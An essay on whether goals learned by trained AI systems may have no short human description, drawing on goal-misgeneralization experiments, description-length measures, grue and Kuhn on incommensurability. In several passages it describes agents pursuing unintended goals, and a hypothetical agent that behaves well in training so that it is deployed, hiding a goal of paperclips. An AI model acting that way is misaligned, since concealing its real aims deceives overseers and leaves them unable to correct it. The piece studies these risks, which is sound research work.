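# Learned goals that human concepts may not capture

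## What would it mean for a goal to lie outside human concepts?

The goal of a trained AI system is whatever its choices are organised to bring about, whether or not its designers intended it. People trying to discover this goal usually start by listing candidates in ordinary words, such as getting a high score, winning a user's approval, or reaching the right-hand edge of the screen. They then look for situations in which the candidates predict different behaviour. This method works only if something close to the true goal is on the list. A goal may be missing because nobody thought of it or because the system conceals it. It may also be missing because it has no short and accurate description in human concepts, even though it is simple in terms of the properties that the network itself computes.

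### How training selects a goal that nobody wrote down

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with very many adjustable values called weights. Reinforcement learning is a common way to set the weights. The network acts in an environment, a program gives the results a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one enters a goal at any point in this procedure. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

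A network contains many computations that influence its actions, and training gives more influence to those that lead to rewarded actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay, considers a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and by getting good marks from a second model. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would do as well as possible in this training. So would an agent that wanted many paperclips to exist in the distant future and behaved well for now because good behaviour leads to deployment, and so would a bundle of narrow habits, each fitted to one kind of test. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these agents may be indistinguishable in training and still act very differently afterward.

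Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point for any learning system in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two sets of weights can both perform well on the training data but disagree on data the system meets later. Which set training produces depends on which solutions the network's design favours and on chance, including the weights' random starting values. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the resulting system remains capable in a new situation, and could pursue the intended goal there, but its behaviour fits some other goal. This can happen even when the reward contained no mistake.

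### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the agents had learned something nearer to "go right" than "get the coin".

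The experimenters also tested a third candidate, "go to the wall", by making the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

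Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. Other remedies change how training levels are chosen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that methods favouring levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable score resist goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly varied levels.

The candidate goals in CoinRun were easy to name in a few words, and a person who watched the agent for a minute would think of "go right" unaided. The candidates in later experiments have mostly been easy to name too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. Nothing in training fixed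 what an agent should do with such a pair, yet a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. This is good evidence that learned goals can be coherent outside training, but not evidence about whether people can name them, because the objects differed only in colour and shape and the scores could hardly have revealed a preference for anything else.

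A game by Shah and colleagues comes a little closer to the difficulty. Their agent gained points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present in the short training episodes. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, though less consistently than "always prefer shields" would predict. Its behaviour fell somewhere between two goals that people have names for.

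### Features, concepts and the human list

A *feature* is a property of the input or the situation that a network tracks and uses in its computation, such as the presence of a vertical edge in an image. A *concept* is a reusable way of grouping cases that either a person or a network can hold. Barez and colleagues similarly define it as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", and allow for concepts with no natural human description. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, adds the practical test that a concept can be taught to another agent to help it with a task. For example, a learner who has grasped "beak" can use it to pick out birds.

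A mind's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. Goals depend on ontologies because, as the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* observes, an agent's goals are specified in terms of its world model. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips must have paperclips, or something that plays the same role, in its model.

A *goal hypothesis* is a stated guess at a system's goal that one can test against its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues give the testing a mathematical form. Let τ be an observed course of behaviour and R a candidate goal, written as a reward function. Then

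η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R),

where η(R) is the probability of the candidate before anyone looks at the behaviour, p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave in this way, and η(R | τ) is the probability of the candidate afterwards. In their worked example the candidates are the accessible squares of a small grid, one goal per square. The formula compares only the candidates in the set. If the true goal is not among them, more behaviour will not bring it in; the probability simply goes to whichever wrong candidate fits best.

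Researchers disagree about what a goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts a behavioural approach, on which one may attribute a goal wherever doing so helps explain and predict behaviour, with a mechanistic approach, on which a goal is a distinct state inside the model. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On the mechanistic view, a goal could lie outside human concepts because a state can exist without anyone having described it. On the behavioural view, a goal is just a useful description, so an indescribable goal seems close to a contradiction unless the description may use the network's own features. The goal would then be one that predicts behaviour well in terms of those features and badly in human terms. Shah and colleagues' definition is compatible with either view, as it does not require an internal representation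 of the goal.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

The usual picture of the gap comes from Been Kim, an AI interpretability researcher. It has two overlapping regions, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both represent. H−M holds what only humans represent, and M−H holds *machine-only concepts*. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that Kim placed in M−H whatever lay behind move 37, a play by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert commentators in 2016.

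A concept can leave M−H when people learn it. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that they judged absent from human games, and four leading grandmasters got better at finding the corresponding moves after studying examples. The drawing may also overstate the overlap. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that concepts which seem shared would differ on careful inspection, so that a machine's "sentiment" would not be quite what people mean by the word. They offer this as a premise, without trying to prove it.

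Others doubt that the gap matters much. Hewitt and colleagues consider the view that existing words are enough, because people often extend their knowledge by combining old words into longer descriptions. They concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it may be too long and cumbersome to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, which conflicts with the idea of indescribable goals. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that the detailed study of network internals cannot succeed unless it is true.

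### Unfamiliar, differently carved, untranslatable

"Machine-only" covers very different distances from human thought, and three grades are worth keeping apart.

An *unfamiliar* concept is new but easy to define. Suppose a program that loads delivery vans learns to limit the number of parcels the driver must move to reach another. No dictionary has a word for these parcels, but one sentence is enough to define them, and depot staff could quickly start calling them "blockers".

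A *differently carved* concept is close to a human one but has different boundaries. Suppose a sorting robot learns from human graders to put ripe fruit in one bin. On the farm where it trained, it agrees with the graders about nearly every piece. But its learned target includes hard plums with a heavy wax coat, excludes a pear variety that stays green when ripe, and includes mangoes only a day after the graders would call them ripe. "Ripe fruit" is a good first description of the target, and adding each exception makes it more accurate, but it is not obvious when the list of exceptions would be complete.

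Something like this has happened on a small scale. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. Yellow on a screen is a mix of red and green, which the network receives as separate channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents had learned to detect the target through one channel or the other, an arbitrary choice that could change with the random seed. "Yellow" was therefore the wrong description of the goal for many of them. This is a mild case, because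 the right description, "bright in the green channel", is hardly longer. But the channel explanation did not cover every result. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and the experimenters could only guess why.

An *untranslatable* concept has no adequate human description. Suppose a network that runs a chemical plant computes an internal quantity from thousands of sensor readings and holds it steady. Engineers can locate the quantity, track it, and raise it to see which valves open. But every account they write of what it stands for fails on the next month's data, even after they add exceptions. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* whether language models contain distinctions of this kind. They separate *designation*, which is picking out an internal feature reliably, from *interpretation*, which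 is saying in human terms what it stands for. The engineers in this example have achieved only designation.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue from counting. All finite descriptions fit in a single endless list, but no such list can cover every possible property of an idealised, continuous space of internal states, so some of those properties have no finite description. That is correct, but, as they acknowledge, it does not show whether trained networks use any such property. Moreover, a network running on a real computer is a finite object, and its weights, together with the rules for running them, are already a finite description of everything it computes. People may still lack a description in their own concepts that is short enough to use. The practical question is therefore about description length, the number of bits it takes to state something in a given language.

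### Strange goals and their neighbours

A system can use unfamiliar concepts to pursue an ordinary goal. AlphaZero is the clearest example. Schut and colleagues note that it pursues the same end in every position, which is to win or, failing that, to draw. Its plans and intermediate aims are what is new. Anyone listing hypotheses about AlphaZero's goal would put the right one first, but could still be baffled by its next move. Evidence that a system uses concepts humans lack is therefore not, by itself, evidence that its goal lies outside human concepts.

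A goal can be hidden and still be easy to express in human concepts. The agent that behaves well in training for the sake of paperclips in the distant future has a goal that is simple to state. Investigators might fail to confirm this goal, because the agent has a reason to act as if it wanted something else, but they could still describe it. Goals that designers did not intend can also be easy to describe, as CoinRun shows. A single goal could, however, be unintended, hidden and impossible to translate into human concepts.

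### The four-step argument

The case for thinking that a goal could escape every human list has four steps:

1. Networks use machine-only concepts.
2. Training builds goals from these concepts.
3. No short human description comes close to a goal of this kind.
4. Human lists of goal hypotheses therefore miss the goal.

Each step can fail while the ones before it hold, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

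To show that networks use machine-only concepts, researchers would have to locate a feature reliably, confirm that changing it changes the behaviour, and find that serious attempts to describe it fail. An unlabelled feature is not enough, because it may only be one that nobody has studied. Barez and colleagues call this area underexplored, since most work looks for concepts that people can readily understand.

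To tell whether training builds goals from such concepts, we need to know what the system's choices depend on. A network might use a strange feature to perceive its surroundings or to plan, but never as part of what it aims at. An experiment could test this by separating the feature from its nearest human counterpart and observing which of them the choices follow, much as the green line separated "yellow" from one of its channels. If training a language model mainly selects and refines a human-like character, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes, that character's goals might be built from human concepts even if other parts of the network are not.

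To support the claim that no short human description comes close to capturing a learned goal, we need to measure how short a description is and how closely it matches the goal. We also need to test descriptions in situations very different from the training data, because "get the coin" described the CoinRun agent's behavior perfectly in training but no longer did when the coin was moved.

The last step concerns both people and machines. To test it, someone would have to give investigators a system whose goal is known to be of this kind, let them revise their hypotheses when predictions fail, and see whether they ever find one accurate enough to predict what the system does next.

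## How can the strangeness of a goal be measured?

One way to measure how far a goal lies from human thought is to count the bits needed to state it. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. For any language L, let D(G; L) be the number of bits in the shortest description in L that picks out the goal G. The *strangeness* of the goal is then

S(G) = D(G; H) − D(G; M),

where H is a human language and M is a language whose words are the network's own features.

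A goal is very strange when it can be described briefly in the network's terms but only at length in human terms. The length of the human description alone would measure only complexity. For example, a goal of keeping two hundred arbitrary appointments takes a long time to state in any language, but nobody would call it alien.

### A world with sixteen kinds of object

Suppose a robot collects objects that are red or green, round or square, large or small, and smooth or rough. This gives 16 kinds of object and eight human predicates, each true of eight kinds. The robot's goal is to collect some set of kinds. Choosing among eight equally likely predicates takes three yes-or-no choices, so "red" takes 3 bits to specify.

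An arbitrary set of six kinds takes many more bits to describe. There are 8,008 ways to choose six kinds from 16, so specifying one takes log₂ 8,008, or about 13 bits, even if the listener already knows that there are six. Suppose the network has eight features, one of which is active for exactly these six kinds. Describing the goal in terms of the network's features then takes 3 bits, so its strangeness is 13 − 3 = 10 bits. If the network has no such feature and must list the kinds as people do, the strangeness is zero. Strangeness can also be negative, as when a network with no feature for redness needs about 14 bits to list the eight red kinds.

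Bédard (2025) derives in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the most economical code gives an item of probability p a length of log₂(1/p) bits. With eight horses of very unequal ability, for example, one can report the winners in 2 bits per race on average instead of 3, because the favourite gets a one-bit name. Investigators can also use the relation in reverse, to set a goal's prior probability from the length of its description. If they do, the 13-bit six-kind goal gets a prior of about 1 in 8,000, and the 3-bit goal "red" gets 1 in 8. Because of this ten-bit difference, they would need ten observations, each twice as probable under the six-kind goal as under "red", to make the two goals equally probable. On this account, a strange goal is one that people can describe but initially consider very improbable.

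People can shorten the description by coining a word. Defining "glim" as the six kinds takes 13 bits once. The vocabulary then has nine words, so each use of a word takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Using "glim" twice takes 19 bits including the definition, compared with 26 bits for listing the kinds twice. But the ninth word also adds a fraction of a bit to each use of the older eight, so if people say "glim" only twice, about 40 uses of the older words cancel the gain. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about real vocabularies, noting that a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would have too few uses to survive. This calculation doesn't address whether people could learn a word like "glim" from examples.

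### Trading length against errors

A description can be useful without being exact. Suppose the robot collects every red kind except the large, rough, red square. Specifying "red" takes 3 bits and naming the exception among 16 kinds takes another 4, for a total of about 7. Listing the seven collected kinds without using "red" would take more than 13 bits.

In general, a two-part description has a rule and a list of corrections:

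D₂(G; L) = the minimum over d of [ |d| + E(G | d) ],

where |d| is the length of a rule d stated in L, and E(G | d) is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. *Meaningful Information* gives the general form, in which the first part describes a machine and the second part is the program from which that machine rebuilds the object. In the robot's world, "red" with k exceptions costs 3 bits plus the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k kinds from 16. That comes to about 7 bits for one exception, 10 for two, 12 for three and 14 for four. With six exceptions the total is 16 bits, the same as a bare yes-or-no list for all the kinds, so "red" no longer saves anything.

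One can also set a tolerable error rate and find the shortest description that stays within it. Repeating this for different error rates gives a curve of errors against description length, and the shape of the curve distinguishes the three grades of distance from human concepts. For an unfamiliar concept, one definition of modest length brings the errors to zero. For a differently carved concept, a short description removes most of the errors, and the rest fall slowly as exceptions are added one at a time. In the example above, "red" takes 3 bits and is right about 15 of the 16 kinds.

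Short descriptions hardly help with an untranslatable concept. For some sets of six kinds, every predicate applies to exactly three of the six. If the robot's goal is one of these sets, "red" wrongly includes five kinds and leaves out three, so it is wrong about half the kinds in the world, and every other single predicate is wrong equally often. A listener can still memorise the six kinds, which takes 13 bits. With millions of kinds, the list would be too long for anyone to use.

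### Most goals are long in every language

The robot's world contains 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sets of kinds. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 binary descriptions of 8 bits or less, so at most 511 sets, under 1% of the total, can have a description that short. This holds for any language in which each description picks out at most one set. Bédard gives the general result that, among bit strings of any given length, more than three quarters have no description more than two bits shorter than the string itself.

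At most 511 sets have short descriptions in the network's language too, so most sets that are long in human language are also long in the network's. Those sets are complex but not strange. Strangeness depends on how many of the network's short sets are also short in human language. If the two collections of 511 were unrelated, they would have about four sets in common (511 × 511 / 65,536), and almost every goal that was simple for the network would be strange. If the same regularities in the world had shaped both languages, the collections might be nearly identical. Counting descriptions doesn't show which case is true. Work on natural latents, which are variables that different minds would have reason to share, addresses this question directly.

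### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of a predicate whose simplicity depends on the language used to express it. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before some future time t, or if it is blue and no one observes it before t. *Bleen* is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits both predicates equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after t.

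Counting the words in a definition cannot show whether "green" or "grue" is simpler in itself, because the count depends on the language. The English definition of "grue" mentions two colours and a time, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before t, and otherwise bleen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from examples requires a distinction between projectible predicates, which one may extend to new cases, and the rest. For Goodman, the difference is that people have successfully projected "green" many times but never "grue".

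The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out an asymmetry between green and grue that remains even if green is defined in terms of grue. A person can see that a thing is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell whether it is grue. The test also applies to networks, since a network with no information about time cannot track grue. However, mentioning time is not enough to disqualify a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang, which is a good concept in cosmology.

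Learned goals raise the same difficulty. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" both fitted every training level, much as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald seen so far. If training favours goals that can be stated briefly in terms of the network's features, a learned goal may look contrived to people and still be the simplest one for the network. Grue itself is only mildly strange, because a single English sentence defines it.

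### How far two languages can differ

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. The length depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For LISP and Python, in Bédard's example, there is a constant b such that

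|C_LISP(x) − C_Python(x)| ≤ b for every string x.

The proof uses a LISP interpreter written in Python. Placing this interpreter in front of any LISP program lets the program run in Python and adds the same number of bits every time. A Python interpreter written in LISP proves the other direction.

English with mathematics added can express any program, so a similar bound holds between people and networks. If b is the length of a full account, in human terms, of how the network computes its features, then D(G; H) ≤ D(G; M) + b, and no goal of that network can have a strangeness greater than b. At worst, people can describe the goal by writing out the network itself, which would take 16 million bits for a network with a million weights of 16 bits each. Similarly, a program can print any string by containing a copy of it, which Bédard uses to show that no string's complexity can be much greater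 than its length.

Kolmogorov expected the constant to be small. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes him as supposing that the complexities given by reasonable languages would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unambiguous. But a goal may be much shorter than a novel, and then the constant can be far larger than the goal's own complexity. The theorem doesn't guarantee a small constant, and *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that in practice it can be arbitrarily large. In the robot's world, stating all eight of the network's features as yes-or-no lists takes 8 × 16 = 128 bits, while listing any goal directly takes at most 16, so the theorem holds there but puts no useful limit on strangeness.

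A strange goal can have a short description in English if the description refers to the network's own features. "Collect whatever activates feature 4,017" is a short sentence, and a number below 25,000 takes less than 15 bits to specify. But the sentence identifies the goal without interpreting it, and is useful only to someone who has the network and can look the feature up. In Bédard's notation for conditional complexity, C(x | y), the goal has a short description given the network, which does not mean it has one without the network. When measuring strangeness, a description should count only if a person without the network can use it to sort new cases.

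Strangeness is also hard to measure because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) explains. A failed search for a short description does not prove that none exists. Investigators can compare only the shortest descriptions found so far in each language, so the difference they measure may be wrong. A careless search for English descriptions makes a goal look stranger than it is, while a poor analysis of the network's features makes it look more ordinary.

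### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues' counting argument concerned an idealised, continuous space of internal states, but it also has a version for real networks, which have finitely many states. If a network can be in N states at some point in its computation, those states have 2^N subsets, each of which is a possible property. People could in principle describe any of these properties by listing the states in its subset, but the list may be too long to be scientifically useful. Pierucci and colleagues call this a complexity gap.

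A layer with 768 activations of 16 bits each has 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible states. Each property of the layer's state corresponds to a subset of these, and a typical subset takes about 2¹²²⁸⁸ bits to specify. Almost all the properties that people could never describe are also ones that no network could ever use, because a network must compute a property to act on it. It cannot compute anything that takes more bits to specify than its weights and the rules for running them, and a trillion weights of 16 bits each come to only about 2⁴⁴ bits.

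Pierucci and colleagues accept that most subsets of states are arbitrary. They count a property as a representation only if an internal structure reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the network's computation. Properties outnumber descriptions, but that gives no reason to expect that the few properties meeting this condition are among those without a description.

### Scoring explanations by their length

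Researchers have applied description length to real networks by way of *sparse autoencoders*. These tools split a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the tool as a way of sending the activity to a friend, within some agreed error. The sender transmits a decoder once. Then, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The cost per token is at most about

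L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary.

A standard autoencoder for one layer of the language model GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits for each feature's strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the layer's 768 raw activations. A dictionary at the other extreme has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but that figure comes from multiplying two terms that the formula adds, and the correct value is about 2,006. The standard autoencoder still uses the fewest bits of the three.

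The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activity while the other two methods lose nothing. The comparison also leaves out the decoder, which contains 25,000 × 768 numbers. At 7 bits each, these would take about 134 million bits to send. As with "glim", the new vocabulary would shorten the total message only after enough use, in this case about 34,000 tokens.

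Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, holding the error constant. The shortest total description used features that looked like pen strokes, each of which could appear in several digits. Smaller autoencoders produced fragments that were harder to interpret, and very large ones produced features close to whole digits. The features that gave the shortest description were therefore also ones people could interpret. But people had drawn the digits with strokes, so the result is weak evidence about domains that humans did not create.

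This score measures length in the network's language, but measuring strangeness also requires the length in human language. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features themselves as the explanation and note that, strictly, someone should still put them into words. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) considers explanations in words but measures their conciseness by the bits needed to describe the underlying features. By that measure, a feature labeled "dog" may take as many bits as one whose label runs to a page of conditions and exceptions.

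Measuring how well human concepts capture a goal would require accounting for the length of the description. An experimenter could ask people to describe an agent's goal in 10, 50 and 250 words, have others predict the agent's choices from each text alone, and plot errors against length. A second plot, for descriptions built from the network's features instead of words, would show how much shorter the network's description is at each level of error. Natural-language autoencoders, which turn internal activity into text and rebuild the activity from the text, offer a similar automated test of descriptions in words.

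### Whose vocabulary, and which errors?

How strange a goal seems depends on whose concepts are used to describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation is always relative to the interpreter's existing concepts and purposes. A chess player can describe a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, in one word, while a beginner needs a sentence. A chess program that aims at forks is therefore a little strange to the beginner but not to the player. To avoid mistaking ordinary ignorance for a limit of human concepts, researchers should measure strangeness against the best-informed people available and give them time to study. The choice of human language probably matters less. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, as Pierucci and colleagues mention, but an English speaker can make the distinction with one adjective.

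The network's vocabulary also depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that sparse autoencoders assume that features are sparse and combine linearly. A large enough dictionary could also contain a single entry for almost any goal. The goal would then have a very short description in the network's language, and would look strange only because of how the experimenter had built the dictionary. Fixing the dictionary before examining the goal, or adding the dictionary's size to the description length, would prevent this.

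A short description can still be hard to understand. Bédard's notes include a formula of a few symbols that generates the first ten billion digits of π, but nobody can tell the billionth digit by looking at it. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of the computing time to the length of the program. A comparable measure for goals would count both the length of the description and the effort of applying it to each new case.

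Real goals are also more complex than sets. An agent that must choose between two objects needs a ranking, and there are 16! ways to rank 16 kinds, so an arbitrary ranking takes about 44 bits to specify. Human vocabulary can still shorten the description when the ranking has structure. A rule such as "red before green, then round before square, then large before small, then smooth before rough" ranks all 16 kinds, and only 384 rules have this form, so specifying one takes less than 9 bits.

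The choice of how to count errors may matter most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose a metric for precision. Suppose that large, rough, red squares, the only red objects the robot ignores, made up one object in a thousand during training. "Red" then predicted the robot's choices 99.9% of the time. If half the objects in a new warehouse are of this kind, the same description will be wrong half the time, even though the robot's goal has not changed. Investigators should therefore weight errors by how often each case will arise where the system is going to act, and by how much harm a wrong prediction would do there, though they may know neither in advance.

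## How has science named things its old concepts could not express?

Before Copernicus, astronomers had no word that grouped the earth with Mars but excluded the sun. Chemists in 1760 had no word for oxygen. These cases are the closest human precedent for encountering a concept that people lack the words to express. They are evidence about how people learn such a concept, how long it takes, and whether a definition would be enough.

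### Kuhn and Feyerabend on incommensurability

Two theories are *incommensurable* if no common vocabulary can express both without loss. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to scientific theories in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled their shared claim that words such as "mass" and "element" often change meaning when the theory changes, so nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

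Kuhn's original idea, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), was broader than this. He argued that rival schools disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, as when physicists rejected Newton's mechanics because it gave no cause for the attraction between bodies. They also use the same words differently. Part of what people once meant by "earth" was something that stays in place, so those who called Copernicus mad for saying that it moved were not simply mistaken. Rival schools even see different things in the same scene. Where one school saw a weight on a string falling slowly under constraint, the next saw a pendulum. Kuhn wrote that such scientists work in different worlds, and admitted that he could not explain the phrase further.

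Feyerabend's version of incommensurability concerned only meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he held that a term takes its meaning from the principles of the theory in which it occurs. "The ball fell down" means to an Aristotelian that impetus pushed the ball towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian that gravity pulled it towards the earth's centre of mass. Because those principles conflict, the sentence has a different meaning in each theory, and a prediction from one theory cannot strictly follow from the other or contradict it. Feyerabend still believed that experiments could decide between such theories. He wanted scientists to keep developing incommensurable rivals to the accepted view, because they may need a rival to find that view's faults.

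Kuhn kept revising the idea until his death in 1996. Howard Sankey, in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), finds little in common between the final version and the original, while McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Kuhn had always meant a local failure affecting small groups of words. In the later version, each scientific community has a *lexicon*, a structured vocabulary that sorts the world into kinds. Two kinds in one lexicon cannot share members unless one contains the other, so nothing is both a dog and a cat. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet and the earth as something else, and Copernicus's did the reverse. An astronomer could not just add Copernicus's word "planet" to Ptolemy's lexicon, because Mars would then belong to both kinds of "planet", and the laws for the two kinds conflict.

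In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn defines translation strictly, as following a manual that replaces each string of words with another and keeps every statement's truth value. A description that lets someone sort nearly all cases correctly would not qualify. But by that looser standard, modern terms can describe many of the old concepts Kuhn uses as examples. A modern astronomer can define a Ptolemaic planet as a body that wanders against the background of the fixed stars. Similarly, Kuhn notes that chemists in 1750 took liquidity to be essential to water, so "H₂O" is a bad translation of their word, because ice and steam are also H₂O. Yet "liquid H₂O" is only one word longer and picks out almost exactly the right samples. The old concept groups things differently, but we can still describe that grouping. The phrase "liquid H₂O" does leave out how the old word worked in reasoning. If liquidity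 is essential to water, then boiling turns water into something else.

### Learning what "force" means

Kuhn's best evidence comes from how physics students learn "force", "mass" and "weight". He observes that definitions play a negligible role. Teachers show students a stretched spring, a muscle at work and a falling stone, and describe other cases in words the students already know. Students also have to unlearn their earlier idea of which motions involve force. To a child, as to Aristotle, a thrown ball is the standard example of forced motion, whereas a falling stone and a spinning top move without force. To a Newtonian, all of these are forced, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed is free of force. Such motion can be seen directly only in interplanetary space. Kuhn still remembered the block of ice sliding on a sheet of glass that had helped him acquire the concept.

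The three words depend on one another, so students must learn them together, along with some of the laws that contain them. A teacher may present the second law, F = ma, as a description of how bodies move and use it to measure mass. Students then discover the law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², by observation. Or the teacher may use the law of gravity to measure mass and leave the second law for students to discover. Both groups of students will apply the words to the same things and agree on every result.

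They would differ only if an observation contradicted Newton's theory, such as an unexpected change in the moon's orbit. Scientists trained by the first route could then consider changing the law of gravity but would feel bound to keep the second law, which is built into what they mean by "mass". Those trained by the other route would feel bound to keep the law of gravity and could consider changing the second law instead. Agreement on all familiar cases therefore doesn't show that two people have the same concept. This gives some support to Hewitt and colleagues' expectation that concepts which people and machines seem to share would differ on careful inspection.

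In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn traced the difficulty to groupings that scientists learn from solved examples. They can make these groupings without being able to answer the question "Similar with respect to what?" Two scientists who group things differently cannot resolve the difference by exchanging definitions, because neither learned the words from a definition. Patton, in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, reports Moti Mizrahi's charge that Kuhn has no good argument for incommensurability. Patton defends Kuhn by reading him as explaining scientific practice, in which training is central. On that reading, the relevant evidence is how students actually learn.

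### What was dephlogisticated air?

According to the phlogiston theory of the eighteenth century, metals and everything that burns contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes into the air when they burn. The theory held that a candle under a jar goes out because the air can hold no more phlogiston. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red powder that mercury forms in hot air, and collected a gas in which candles burned very brightly. He concluded that this gas contained very little phlogiston and could therefore absorb a lot of it, so he named it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier instead explained burning as the combination of a substance with a part of the air that he named oxygen.

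It is hard to say what Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to. It literally means air with its phlogiston removed, and chemists now hold that phlogiston never existed. But if the term referred to nothing, his reports of how well candles burned in the gas were about nothing, yet they seem true. If it always referred to oxygen, his theoretical statements were false claims about oxygen, though they seem to describe something that does not exist.

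Philip Kitcher argued in a 1978 paper that different uses of "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things. Priestley's words referred to oxygen when he meant the gas he had just produced and breathed, but they had no referent when he meant whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. Kitcher's *Genes* (1982) developed this into a general account of conceptual change. A term has a *reference potential*, the set of ways its users can fix what they are talking about, and that set changes as the science develops. No single modern expression can replace "dephlogisticated air" everywhere, but a modern chemist can follow Priestley by asking what he was talking about on each occasion.

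The uses are hard to tell apart. When Priestley wrote that he had breathed dephlogisticated air, he presumably meant the gas in the vessel and also believed it to be air without phlogiston, and we can't tell from his sentence which of the two fixed the reference. *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements* (2018) suggests that the whole name caused less trouble than its parts, because "dephlogisticated air" matched other chemists' names for oxygen almost exactly, whereas the adjective "dephlogisticated" alone had no equivalent in the new chemistry. Some other names matched less well. *Chemical Revolution*, a set of university lecture slides, gives nitric oxide as the modern equivalent of Priestley's "nitrous air", but lists both methane and hydrogen under "inflammable air".

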